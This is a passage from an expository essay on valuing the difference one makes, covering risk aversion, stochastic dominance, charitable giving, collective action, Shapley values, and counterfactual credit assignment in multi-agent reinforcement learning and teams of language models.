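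Moving the steel therefore stochastically dominates doing nothing, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Moving it is certain to yield at least 1,000 clips, while doing nothing has only a 50 per cent chance of that. Both have a 50 per cent chance of yielding at least 10,000, but only moving can yield 11,000. So every agent that maximises the expected value of an increasing function of the number of clips will move the steel, however risk-averse it is.

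Moving the steel does not dominate in the stricter *statewise* sense, which requires an option to do at least as well in every state and better in some state that might be actual. If the west keeps its power, doing nothing turns out better. Difference-making preferences of the kinds described here respect statewise dominance, since an option that produces more clips in a given state also makes a greater difference there. They can violate stochastic dominance because they depend on which state each result occurs in.

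### The conflict with benevolence

According to Greaves and colleagues, a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another if and only if it is better. They argue that such a person would never prefer a stochastically dominated option, and they illustrate this with a coin toss that affects how good the world is:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
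| B | 10 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 |

A and C both give equal chances of 10 and 20, so a benevolent person should be indifferent between them. For any positive x, B is as good as C on heads and better on tails, so a benevolent person should prefer B to A. But A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 20 + x on tails. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of the difference it makes prefers A whenever x is less than 20, even though B's average value approaches 25 as x approaches 20 and A's is only 15.

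Anyone who rejects this argument would have to say that A is better than C, and so that it matters whether the 20 comes with heads or with tails. Nothing about the resulting world supports this. The only relevant difference between A and C is how much of the 20 would have been there anyway, and a person who cares about that cares about more than how good the world is.

The problem also arises outside contrived cases in which the same coin or power cut determines both the baseline and the result of the action. In the earlier example about Egypt, the background was independent, and a 1 per cent chance of adding 1,000 units stochastically dominated a guaranteed unit. An agent that takes the square root of the difference it makes scores the guaranteed unit at 1 and the gamble at 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, so it chooses the dominated option. If Tarsney is right about how uncertain we are of the value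 of the rest of the universe, many ordinary cautious choices are also stochastically dominated.

### What counts as doing nothing

The agent that gives losses double weight also has to choose a baseline. If the trucks have already arrived and will take the steel east unless the agent cancels them, doing nothing leads to option Z. Cancelling now gains 9,000 clips if the west has power and loses 11,000 if the east does, so it scores 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 2 × 11 = −6.5. The agent lets the trucks leave, although it would not have ordered them itself. The prospects are the same whether or not the trucks are already ordered, but the agent keeps to whichever plan is in place.

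Aversion to losses can also lead to paralysis. Suppose driving to work changes the dates of next year's storms without making storms any more or less likely. In some futures the drive causes a storm, and in others it prevents one. An agent that gives the storms it causes twice as much weight as the storms it prevents has a reason to stay at home, and almost any action could have remote effects like these.

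A more symmetrical curve would help. If the agent takes the square root of the size of each gain or loss and then restores its sign, moving the steel scores 0.5 × (√11 − √9) ≈ 0.16, so the agent moves it. The storms cancel out too. But this curve is the ordinary square root for gains, so the agent would still choose A over B in the coin example.

Another repair is to compare results by rank instead of by state. The agent subtracts the worst result of doing nothing from the worst result of the action, and the best from the best. Moving the steel then counts as a gain of 1,000 clips in both comparisons, and the agent will never choose inaction over an option that dominates it. However, moving the steel doesn't make a difference of 1,000 clips in any state. Someone who wanted to value the difference they make has no clear reason to value this number instead.

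### Splitting a donation

Many donors may be averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a charity that distributes bednets against malaria and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks that the bednets are slightly better on average, but that each programme has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run. Many people in his position would split the money, which might reduce the chance of doing no good at all to 25 per cent.

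Suppose the whole $1,000 would do 10.4 units of good if the bednets work, or 10 if the worm treatment works, and the chances are independent. Giving everything to the bednet charity does 5.2 units of good on average, while splitting does 5.1. If Mustafa takes the square root of his own difference, bednets alone score 1.61 and splitting scores 1.93, so he splits. If he instead takes the square root of the total good in the world, which would be 10,000 units without him, he gives everything to the bednets, because the curve is almost straight over so short a stretch.

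Lara Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* defends splitting as a way to avoid risk. For someone who cares about the total, the strength of such a defence depends partly on the model of risk aversion. Buchak is known for a model in which the agent gives extra weight to the outcomes that rank worst. If Mustafa knew how good the rest of the world was, this extra weight could give him a reason to split, however large that value was. But suppose his uncertainty about the rest of the world is far larger than any difference $1,000 could make, and his donation's success is independent of how good the rest of the world is. Then the donation has little effect on which outcomes rank worst, and he loses most of his reason to split.

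Evie, another donor in the paper, could spend her $1,000 on preventing human extinction or give it to a health charity. She thinks preventing extinction has the higher expected value, but she prefers the health charity because the chance that her money prevents extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. Aversion to risk in the total would not obviously support her choice, and might even favour preventing extinction, because extinction is among the outcomes a cautious person most wants to avoid. She might say that she ignores tiny probabilities, but the probability of extinction may be much larger than the tiny probability that *her donation* prevents it.

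Donors may have other motives for avoiding risk. *I Choose For You* (2026) describes an experiment by the economist Christine Exley in which people were less willing to give when the charity's gain was riskier. Exley concluded that people use risk as an excuse to be selfish. This cannot explain Evie's choice, since she gives away $1,000 either way, but it suggests that not every refusal to fund a risky project reflects a considered preference about making a difference.

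The same question arises in research for larger donors. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* is part of a series by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, on alternatives to maximising expected value and on whether maximisers must put existential risk first. In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that spreads donations across global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The fund's model scores each option under eight risk profiles, from plain expected value to profiles that give significant extra weight to avoiding harm. The model applies these profiles to estimates of what additional money achieves, so the cautious ones express aversion to risk in the difference the money makes.

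The organisation also gives reasons for diversifying that do not depend on this kind of aversion. It is uncertain about moral questions, such as how to weigh animal suffering against human lives, and it expects each option to become less cost-effective as it receives more money. The second reason is strong for the $200 million budget in the model but barely applies to Mustafa, whose $1,000 is too small to exhaust the best opportunities at either charity.

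### When everyone plays it safe

Difference-making preferences can have worse effects when several people have them. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe project saves two people for certain but does harm equivalent to the loss of x lives. The risky project saves four people or nobody, with equal probability. The risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so if Rio and Renzo both choose them, exactly one succeeds and saves four people.

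Suppose x is 0.9, and each of them judges a project by the expected square root of their own difference. The safe project scores √1.1 ≈ 1.05 and the risky one scores 0.5 × √4 = 1, so both choose the safe project. Together they do as much good as saving 2.2 lives. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four.

Talking to each other would not help. Even if Rio knows that Renzo has chosen the risky project, Rio's own risky project still adds either four lives or none, so Rio still prefers the safe one. Somebody with the same aversion to risk in the total number of lives saved would choose the risky project too, because two risky projects guarantee four lives, while adding a safe one to Renzo's leaves the total at either 1.1 or 5.1.

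Benevolent people can also end up with a result nobody wants. Two friends who prefer curry to pizza may each go to the pizza restaurant because each expects to find the other there. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. But meeting at the curry restaurant is also an equilibrium, and the friends could agree to meet there with a phone call.

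Greaves and colleagues define *strong collective defeat* to exclude such accidents. It occurs when people agree on all the probabilities and, for every Nash equilibrium, some other combination of choices is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Rio and Renzo meet this condition, since their only equilibrium is for both to choose the safe project. People who agree on the probabilities and maximise the expected value of the same utility function never meet it. They all rank the combinations in the same order, so nobody can improve on the best one by departing from it, and it is therefore an equilibrium.

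The conclusion that Rio and Renzo are not truly benevolent needs a further premise, which is that truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to strong collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues provide a counterexample to a simple version of this themselves. Hong and Liu both care only about the total number of lives saved, but Hong is averse to risk in that total and Liu is neutral. A coin toss and their choices determine how many people live. With particular numbers, the case looks like this:

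| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hong chooses A** | 50 on heads, 150 on tails | 1 on heads, 201 on tails |
| **Hong chooses B** | 98 for certain | 49 on heads, 149 on tails |

If Hong takes the square root of the total, she prefers B whatever Liu does. Liu prefers B too, because it always has the higher average. They end up saving 49 or 149 people, when they could have saved 50 or 150.

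One response is that benevolence requires a particular attitude to risk, so at least one of Hong and Liu is not fully benevolent. Another is that Hong and Liu fail because their attitudes to risk differ, and could have avoided the problem by adopting the same one, whereas Rio and Renzo fail even though their preferences are identical. The second response is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on which failures we blame on preferences. Greaves and colleagues accept that the argument is not conclusive. The argument from stochastic dominance requires no such judgement, and it applies to a single person acting alone.

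Rio and Renzo could also avoid this problem by being risk-averse about the difference they make together. But it is unclear why the group should include only the two of them. If it includes everyone, the baseline is a world in which nobody does anything, and each person is barely concerned with their own contribution any more.

### Unknown probabilities

People also tend to avoid *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. An agent might feel the same about its own difference, and prefer supporting a well-tested health programme to reducing extinction risk because nobody knows how likely efforts to reduce that risk are to succeed. But the overall risk of extinction is already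 ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that trying to reduce it makes it more ambiguous.

Greaves and colleagues show that this preference can also lead to collective defeat. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from the urn she chose is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does slightly more good, say 10.5 lives' worth. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they guarantee 10.5 lives' worth of good by both choosing the unknown urn but only 10 by both choosing the known one.

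Now suppose Bussaba thinks that the chance of a black ball from the unknown urn is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. Her expected difference from that urn is between 4.2 and 6.3 lives, compared with 5 from the known one. On one common model, she takes a weighted average of the best and worst expectations, with a weight α on the worst:

(1 − α) × 6.3 + α × 4.2 = 6.3 − 2.1α

This is less than 5 if α is more than about 0.62. If Bussaba and Rochana are both that pessimistic, they both choose the known urn and certainly do less good.

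The case against ambiguity aversion is weaker than the case against risk aversion, because an agent can be averse to ambiguity about the difference it makes and still never prefer a stochastically dominated option. The objection to ambiguity aversion therefore rests on collective defeat, and anyone who thinks that Hong and Liu are both benevolent has some reason to doubt that objection.

### Meaning and integrity

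Greaves and colleagues claim that some difference-making preferences are not benevolent, but they do not claim that such preferences are always morally wrong. They suggest that people with these preferences may want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant, while someone who gives the same amount to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing.

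It is natural to want to make a large difference oneself, but this desire has limits. Suppose Jon learns that he has a disease, which may be severe or mild. The severe form would take 20 years off his life, and therapy could win back six of them. The mild form would take three years, and therapy could win back two. He might get some satisfaction from winning back six years instead of two, but it would be crazy to hope for the severe form, because he would die 13 years earlier. It is hard to see why he should hope for a deadlier landslide because he could save more strangers from it.

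Greaves and colleagues also doubt that the appeal to meaning is coherent for people who want to find meaning through benevolence. If those people learn that their preferences work against benevolence, they can no longer say that acting on those preferences makes their lives more benevolent and so more meaningful. This reply is convincing for such people, but it does not apply to a surgeon who wants to heal people herself and admits that this is a personal ambition.

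Integrity may seem to offer a stronger defence. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined Jim, a traveller who comes upon a captain about to execute twenty captives. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will free the rest. Williams thought utilitarians leave out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

But Jim's case does not support valuing the difference one makes. If he does nothing, twenty people die, and if he shoots, one does. Shooting makes a difference of 19 lives, with no risk, so an agent that values its difference will shoot without hesitation. Jim is reluctant because of the kind of act he would perform, which the formula for difference made does not include. Greaves and colleagues add that people who want to make a difference usually mean to be benevolent, whereas Jim's reason not to shoot openly conflicts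 with benevolence.

Other defences avoid the appeal to one's own life. A citizen may be dismayed if a health ministry closes clinics to fund research that has a 1 per cent chance of success, even if the research would save more lives on average. The citizen isn't seeking personal glory, so a dislike of futile effort need not be self-centred. But the argument from stochastic dominance doesn't depend on whose difference is in question. Caring about a whole community's difference can also make an agent bolder. If 1,000 people each back a different project with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. (This is less reassuring for donations to prevent extinction, which may all prove unnecessary together.)

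A more practical defence is that we know far more about what our actions add than about how good the world is overall. A donor can estimate how many lives a shipment of bednets will save, but has no idea of the total value of the universe. This is a good reason to think in terms of differences, but it doesn't justify being risk-averse about them, because a risk-neutral donor can already ignore the total, as proved at the start.

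Improvement over time is also different from the difference an agent makes. Many people think that a life that begins in misery and ends in happiness is better than one with the same amount of happiness in the opposite order. If improvement is valuable in itself, a value function can count it as part of the outcome. But a town that would have recovered from a flood without help improves just as much as one that recovers because of a donor, and a donor who slows a town's decline makes a difference even though nothing improves.

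## Outcomes produced by many agents

Suppose two drones photograph the same flooded village for a rescue team. The photographs are worth 10, and either drone could have taken them alone. If drone A had stayed at base, the team would still have photographs worth 10, so A makes a difference of 10 − 10 = 0. The same is true of drone B. But if both had stayed at base, the team would have no photographs, so together the drones make a difference of 10.

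An outcome is *overdetermined* when it has more than one sufficient cause. For example, Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so we would probably still have it if either had never lived.

The differences that individuals make can also add up to more than the difference they make together. Suppose Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a clinic that needs $2,000 to open and would produce 16 units of value. The clinic would not open if either gift were missing, so Alice and Bob each make a difference of 16. Their separate differences add up to 32, but together they make a difference of only 16.

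Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic in either case. Each of a child's parents made the difference between one child and none, and nobody concludes that there must be two children. Let V(AB) be the value if both agents act, V(A) and V(B) the values if only one does, and V(0) the value if neither does. The separate differences add up to the joint difference only if

V(AB) + V(0) = V(A) + V(B)

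which holds when each agent adds the same amount whatever the other does. For the drones, the left side is 10 and the right side is 20. It can therefore be true of every member of a group that their action makes no difference, and false of the group.

### The inefficacy argument

That possibility is the basis of an argument that many people use to excuse themselves:

1. You have a reason to avoid an act because of some bad outcome only if avoiding the act would make a difference to that outcome.
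2. Farms will raise the same number of chickens whether or not you buy this one.
3. So the suffering of farmed chickens gives you no reason not to buy it.

The same argument seems to show that voting in a large election is pointless. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) explains why the argument is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They can accept that some acts with good results still seem wrong for other reasons. But here the only thing wrong with the purchases is their combined result, and a consequentialist apparently has no grounds for criticising any single purchase.

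Derek Parfit held in *Reasons and Persons* that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but on Parfit's view each still acted wrongly. To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

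This gives the right answer about the gunmen, but Kagan doubts that a group's duties can determine what an individual should do. It is unclear whether each member inherits the group's duty, and what a member should do if that duty conflicts with one of their own. Evaluating sets of acts is also a poor guide for the drones. A and B together do 10 units of good, but that is no reason for A to stay at the village if it could be useful elsewhere.

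### Thresholds and buffers

Kagan's own answer is that the second step of the inefficacy argument is only probably true. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one causes a farm to raise 25 more chickens. A customer who does not know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of making that purchase, so its expected effect is

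(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

The size of the crate doesn't matter. If chickens came in crates of 1,000, each purchase would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order for another crate, so the expected effect would still be one chicken. If a chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it, buying one has a negative expected value.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that customers often know more than this. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the rest. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. The correct formula for one more purchase is

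expected effect = extra T-shirts printed × probability that this purchase triggers the extra printing

The expected effect would be one T-shirt only if the probability were 1 in 5,000. But suppose the other customers' purchases follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that they buy exactly 18,000 is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect is about 0.00000006 T-shirts.

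Budolfson is right that the average effect of everyone's purchases need not equal the expected effect of the next one. Whether chickens are like T-shirts depends partly on how predictable sales are compared with the size of an order. Suppose the butcher orders in crates of 25 and his sales vary with a standard deviation of only ten chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is then between 0.9 and 1.1 chickens wherever the next threshold lies, because a customer has little idea whether sales are close to the point where he orders another crate.

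That calculation assumes that the butcher's orders follow his sales. If he orders the same number every week and throws out what he doesn't sell, an extra purchase just means he throws out one less chicken. Budolfson argues that every stage of a supply chain has small but reliable buffers of this kind, which make the chance that a purchase affects production almost infinitesimal. He adds that ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, so a one-cent change in the price of beef would barely affect them. Alastair Norcross, who had defended a calculation similar to Kagan's, replied in 2020 that appeals to complicated causal mechanisms do not undermine it.

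Electricity is one of Budolfson's less convincing examples. He says switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power plants produce, because nobody at a plant could measure the change. But the energy for a light bulb has to come from somewhere, and a grid has to match supply to demand continuously. An effect can be too small to measure without being much smaller than the average effect.

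Buffers also can't make every purchase ineffective if the purchases together have an effect. Suppose a million fewer purchases would lead farms to raise 900,000 fewer chickens. If we remove the purchases one at a time, their individual effects must add up to 900,000 chickens, an average of 0.9 each, so most of the effects can be zero only if some are very large. Budolfson quotes a similar argument by Allan Gibbard, but it doesn't refute Budolfson, because you may still know that the purchase you are considering has no effect.

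Buffers make it less clear that individuals and groups have different reasons. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) argues that if buffers remove an individual's reason to cooperate, they remove the group's reason too. Even if 1,000 extra customers buy Richard's T-shirts, he will almost certainly print no more than usual, so they have no more reason to stay away together than separately. Individual and group reasons still differ only when the group is large enough to exceed the buffer. If all of Richard's customers stopped buying, he would presumably stop printing, but one customer who expects the others to keep buying cannot bring that about.

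The chance of deciding an election is just as sensitive to what the voter knows. Suppose a million other people vote for one of two candidates. If each independently has exactly a 51 per cent chance of choosing the favourite, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. If the favourite's underlying support is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. In that case, if the better candidate's government would benefit each of a million people by $100 more than the other's, a vote for that candidate has an expected value of about $1,000. The value is higher for a voter who accepts evidential decision theory and also counts the votes of people who reason the same way.

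### Helping without making a difference

Some harms may have no threshold. In a case that Kagan adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch adds so little current that the victim can't tell whether 777 or 778 are on, but all thousand together cause terrible pain. If only the felt pain matters, no single switch seems to make things worse.

Kagan argues that even this case has thresholds. If the victim had to say after each switch whether he was in more pain than at the start, his answer would have to change from "no" to "yes" somewhere, and your switch could be the one that changes it. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that the line between being in pain and not may be vague, so there need not be a particular switch at which the pain gets worse. She is also sceptical of expected value as a general answer. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances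 and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that she divides the relevant cases into those with a tiny chance of making a difference and those with a chance of making only a tiny difference.

In a 2017 paper, Nefsky proposed that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Roughly, your act can help if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, when you act, the outcome might still fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way. Suppose thousands of people each pour a cup of water into a tank for thirsty travellers. No traveller would notice one cup more or less, but each cup can help as long as the tank might still end up with too little water. Another cup is superfluous once the tank is certain to be full.

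Gunnemyr (2021) argues in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that you have a reason to act when acting makes a good outcome more *secure*, which roughly means moving it closer to happening or further from not happening. An act can do this even if the outcome will happen anyway. He thinks that flipping one of the thousand switches makes the victim's pain more secure and is therefore one of its causes.

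Both proposals explain why a contribution can seem worthwhile when its effect is invisible, but it is harder to see how much the contribution is worth. To choose between spending the afternoon pouring one cup of water and driving a sick child to hospital, you need to know how strong each reason is. Expected value provides a comparison, and it can also explain some of the appeal of security. If each drone has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking down, the expected value is 9 with one drone at the village and 9.9 with two. The backup drone therefore adds 0.9 in expected value, although it makes no difference on most days.

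### Dividing the credit

If the aim is to divide credit for an outcome, the standard tool is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the agents joining a project one at a time, in a random order. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all the possible orders. For n agents, the formula is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]**

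where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the value S would produce by itself. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined when i arrives.

The drones can arrive in two orders. A adds 10 units if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. B's is also 5, and the two values add up to the 10 units that the photographs are worth. For the clinic, Alice and Bob each have a Shapley value of 8.

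This formula is the only one with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, agents whose contributions are interchangeable get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's share in two separate projects is the sum of its shares in each. Dividing the total equally among the agents would give a share even to one that adds nothing, and would ignore how hard each agent is to replace. Suppose a charity and any one of three equally good applicants can together produce 100 units of value. The charity's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3, whereas their counterfactual differences are 100 and 0.

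Some effective altruists have argued that people should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Suppose ten people each publish the same harmful program, and the first publication would do all the damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have done the damage anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of it. The Shapley value also removes the advantage of waiting until someone else has paid for half of a clinic and then claiming credit for the whole clinic.

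They also argue that the Shapley value leads to better choices. Suppose Alice and Bob could each spend $1,000 on a separate project worth 10 instead of funding the clinic. If both fund the clinic, each has a counterfactual impact of 16, which is more than 10, but together they produce 16 instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 8 with the clinic and 10 with the separate projects, so people who maximise their Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

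This works only if both are still free to choose. Suppose Bob has already given his money to the clinic and cannot get it back. If Alice joins him, her Shapley value is 8 and the world gets 16. If she funds her own project, her Shapley value is 10, Bob's money is wasted, and the world gets 10. If she maximises her Shapley value, the world therefore gets 6 less. Counterfactual impact gives the right answer because it compares the worlds that Alice can choose between.

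A drone that maximises its Shapley value can also make the worse choice. Suppose drone A could leave the village to photograph a road, and the photographs would be worth 4. Its Shapley value is 5 at the village and would be 4 at the road, so it would stay if it maximised that value, and the total would be 10 instead of 14. Kagan makes the same objection to equal shares, with a case in which five people save 25 lives although four people would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, the unnecessary fifth rescuer appears to have an excuse for not saving someone else.

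One can therefore reply to the proposal that counterfactual impact was never supposed to add up across people. Alice needs to know what her money will do, given what Bob is likely to do with his. If they can talk before either has paid, they should compare the results of their joint options, 16 and 20, and choose the separate projects, which they can do without assigning credit to anyone.

Credit matters more for dividing a prize or a bill. Even then, the Shapley value depends on who counts as a separate agent. If we also count the builder and doctor the clinic needs, Alice's share falls from 8 to 4, although her money has the same effect as before. When two people's actions were both necessary for a loss, a court may avoid dividing it by holding either of them liable for all of it and leaving them to settle the shares between themselves.

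### Rewarding the members of a team

Engineers have to assign credit when they train several machines to work together. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high score. If every drone in a team of 100 is scored on G, the value of what the whole team achieves, it is hard to tell whether a good result was caused by one drone's choice or by those of the other 99.

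The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied *difference rewards* as a solution. Agent i's reward is

**Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with i's replaced by a default)**

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they call one version the "wonderful life utility", because it resembles the change in the world's value if the agent had never existed. (In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him.)

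Suppose staying at base is the default, drone B is at the village, and nobody is photographing a damaged bridge, a task worth 6.

| Drone A's action | Team score G | G with A at base | A's reward D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the village | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Photograph the bridge | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Moving to the bridge raises both G and D by 6. The term that D subtracts depends on the other agents and the default, but not on what A does, so D ranks A's actions exactly as the team score does. Wolpert and Tumer call such rewards *factored*. The default can be almost anything. If the default were photographing the bridge, A's reward would be 10 − 16 = −6 at the village and 16 − 16 = 0 at the bridge, which are still 6 apart.

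D is useful because it can remove noise, in the same way that background value cancels out of a choice. Suppose 100 drones work at separate sites, and the value each one adds varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. One drone is testing whether a new camera angle adds 1 unit. The team score varies with a standard deviation of about 10 because of the other 99 drones, so the drone would have to try each angle about 800 times to estimate the gain to within a standard error of 0.5. With D, the other drones' results appear in both terms and cancel. Only the drone's own randomness remains, and eight trials of each angle are enough.

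Some noise can remain. For instance, if another drone sometimes visits the bridge, the value of A's trip there depends on what that drone does. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, rewards cannot both be factored and free every agent's learning from noise. It describes an alternative, the *aristocrat utility*, which compares an agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed default.

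Difference rewards also do not solve coordination problems. If both drones are at the village and both learn that the bridge would earn them 6, they may both move, leaving the village unphotographed and lowering the team score from 10 to 6. Each calculated its reward correctly on the assumption that the other would stay. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) states that the best joint behaviour in a factored system is a Nash equilibrium of the agents' private rewards. There may also be worse equilibria. If Alice and Bob were programs that had both learned to fund the clinic, neither would gain by switching alone, and they might never discover the separate projects.

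### Learning the counterfactual

Calculating D requires knowing what the team would have scored if one agent had done something else. A simulator can provide the answer, but at the cost of an extra simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA that learns to estimate it instead. During training, a neural network called a *critic* sees the whole situation and predicts the team's future score, Q, for any combination of actions. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and chooses actions with certain probabilities, π. COMA judges agent a's action by

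**Aᵃ = Q(state, everyone's actions) − Σ π(u) × Q(state, others' actions, u)**

where the sum runs over every action u that the agent could have taken. The agent's usual behaviour in that situation replaces the default, so nobody has to choose one.

Suppose drone A chooses the village or the bridge with equal probability while B is at the village. The expected team score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13. A therefore receives −3 for going to the village and +3 for going to the bridge. The gap is still 6, and A becomes more likely to choose the bridge.

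Subtracting the average doesn't bias the learning. COMA adjusts an agent's probabilities in the direction ∇ log π(u), weighted by the score. Since the average, b, is the same for every action, its expected contribution is

Σ π(u) × ∇ log π(u) × b = b × ∇ Σ π(u) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The critic can also make all the comparisons for one agent at once. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 possible combinations of actions, but once the network knows what the other four did, it needs to output only ten numbers.

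Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, giving each unit its own agent and a limited field of view. The most informative comparison is with a version that had a similar critic but compared each action with a prediction for the situation as a whole, without fixing what the other agents did. These are the average percentages of battles won:

| Battle | Without the counterfactual baseline | COMA | Simple hand-written strategy |
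|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA had the higher average in every battle, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in three of the four. In the last battle it did worse than a strategy in which units ran into range and attacked one enemy at a time. The teams were small by later standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest. But the idea has since become useful for training teams of language models, where each action is a whole message.

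### Teams of language models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, uses it to give an answer. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score when the Solver works alone, so the Thinker earns nothing for reasoning the Solver didn't need. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so Li and colleagues instead give it a mixture of the team's score and its solo score.

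With the main training method, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward for all four models on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller set of competition problems, one model's accuracy rose from 20 to 35 per cent and another's fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent. With a different training method, one model scored 84.4 per cent on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0 per cent with a shared reward. The counterfactual runs also used more computation. These results are modest evidence that counterfactual credit helps, and it may help little when the Solver can do most of the problems alone.

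*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticises measuring an agent's contribution by removing the agent. This measures the value of having the agent there, whereas training requires a measure of whether one message was better than another. Suppose a team succeeds 90 per cent of the time after a good plan, 60 per cent after a poor one, and 50 per cent with no plan. Compared with no plan, even the poor plan gets a credit of +10 points. If the agent writes good and poor plans equally often, the average success rate is 75 per cent, and compared with that average the good plan gets +15 and the poor one −15. Both comparisons rank the two plans the same way, but comparisons between different agents, or between different stages of the work, can be misleading.

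C3 goes back to the moment before an agent sends a message, substitutes several alternatives the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish the task each time. It then compares the average score after each message with the scores after the other alternatives. Because the team communicates only through text, a complete record of that text is enough to restart the team from any point. A physical robot can't be restarted this way, which is one reason earlier researchers trained critics to predict the counterfactual.

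Chen and colleagues measured each method's accuracy by comparing its ranking of alternative messages with a reference ranking based on 16 runs per message. C3, using four runs per message, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better. A two-agent team trained with C3 also scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the stronger of two rival methods.

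C3 is accurate only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. If one agent has sent an email to a customer, restoring the text does not unsend the email. The method also needs more computation as teams do more. If only eight runs are available to assess five messages, each message gets fewer than two on average, which is too few to compare runs for every message. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this growth in computation as C3's main limitation.

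*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes a 2025 method called SCAR that assigns credit to parts of a model's output by their Shapley values. This avoids part of the earlier objection because it divides up a reward that the model has already received. But training on the shares also affects what the model does next, so it matters whether the shares rank its options correctly.

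*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) presents TWICE, a method that reduces the noise left when a program runs both the actual and the alternative choice by giving both runs the same random numbers. If each run's score has a variance of 1 and the runs are independent, the difference between the scores has a variance of 2. If sharing random numbers gives the scores a correlation of 0.8, that variance falls to 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the same precision takes a fifth as many pairs of runs. The method works for tools that always give the same response to the same request, or whose responses the system has stored.

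### Effects that pass through other agents

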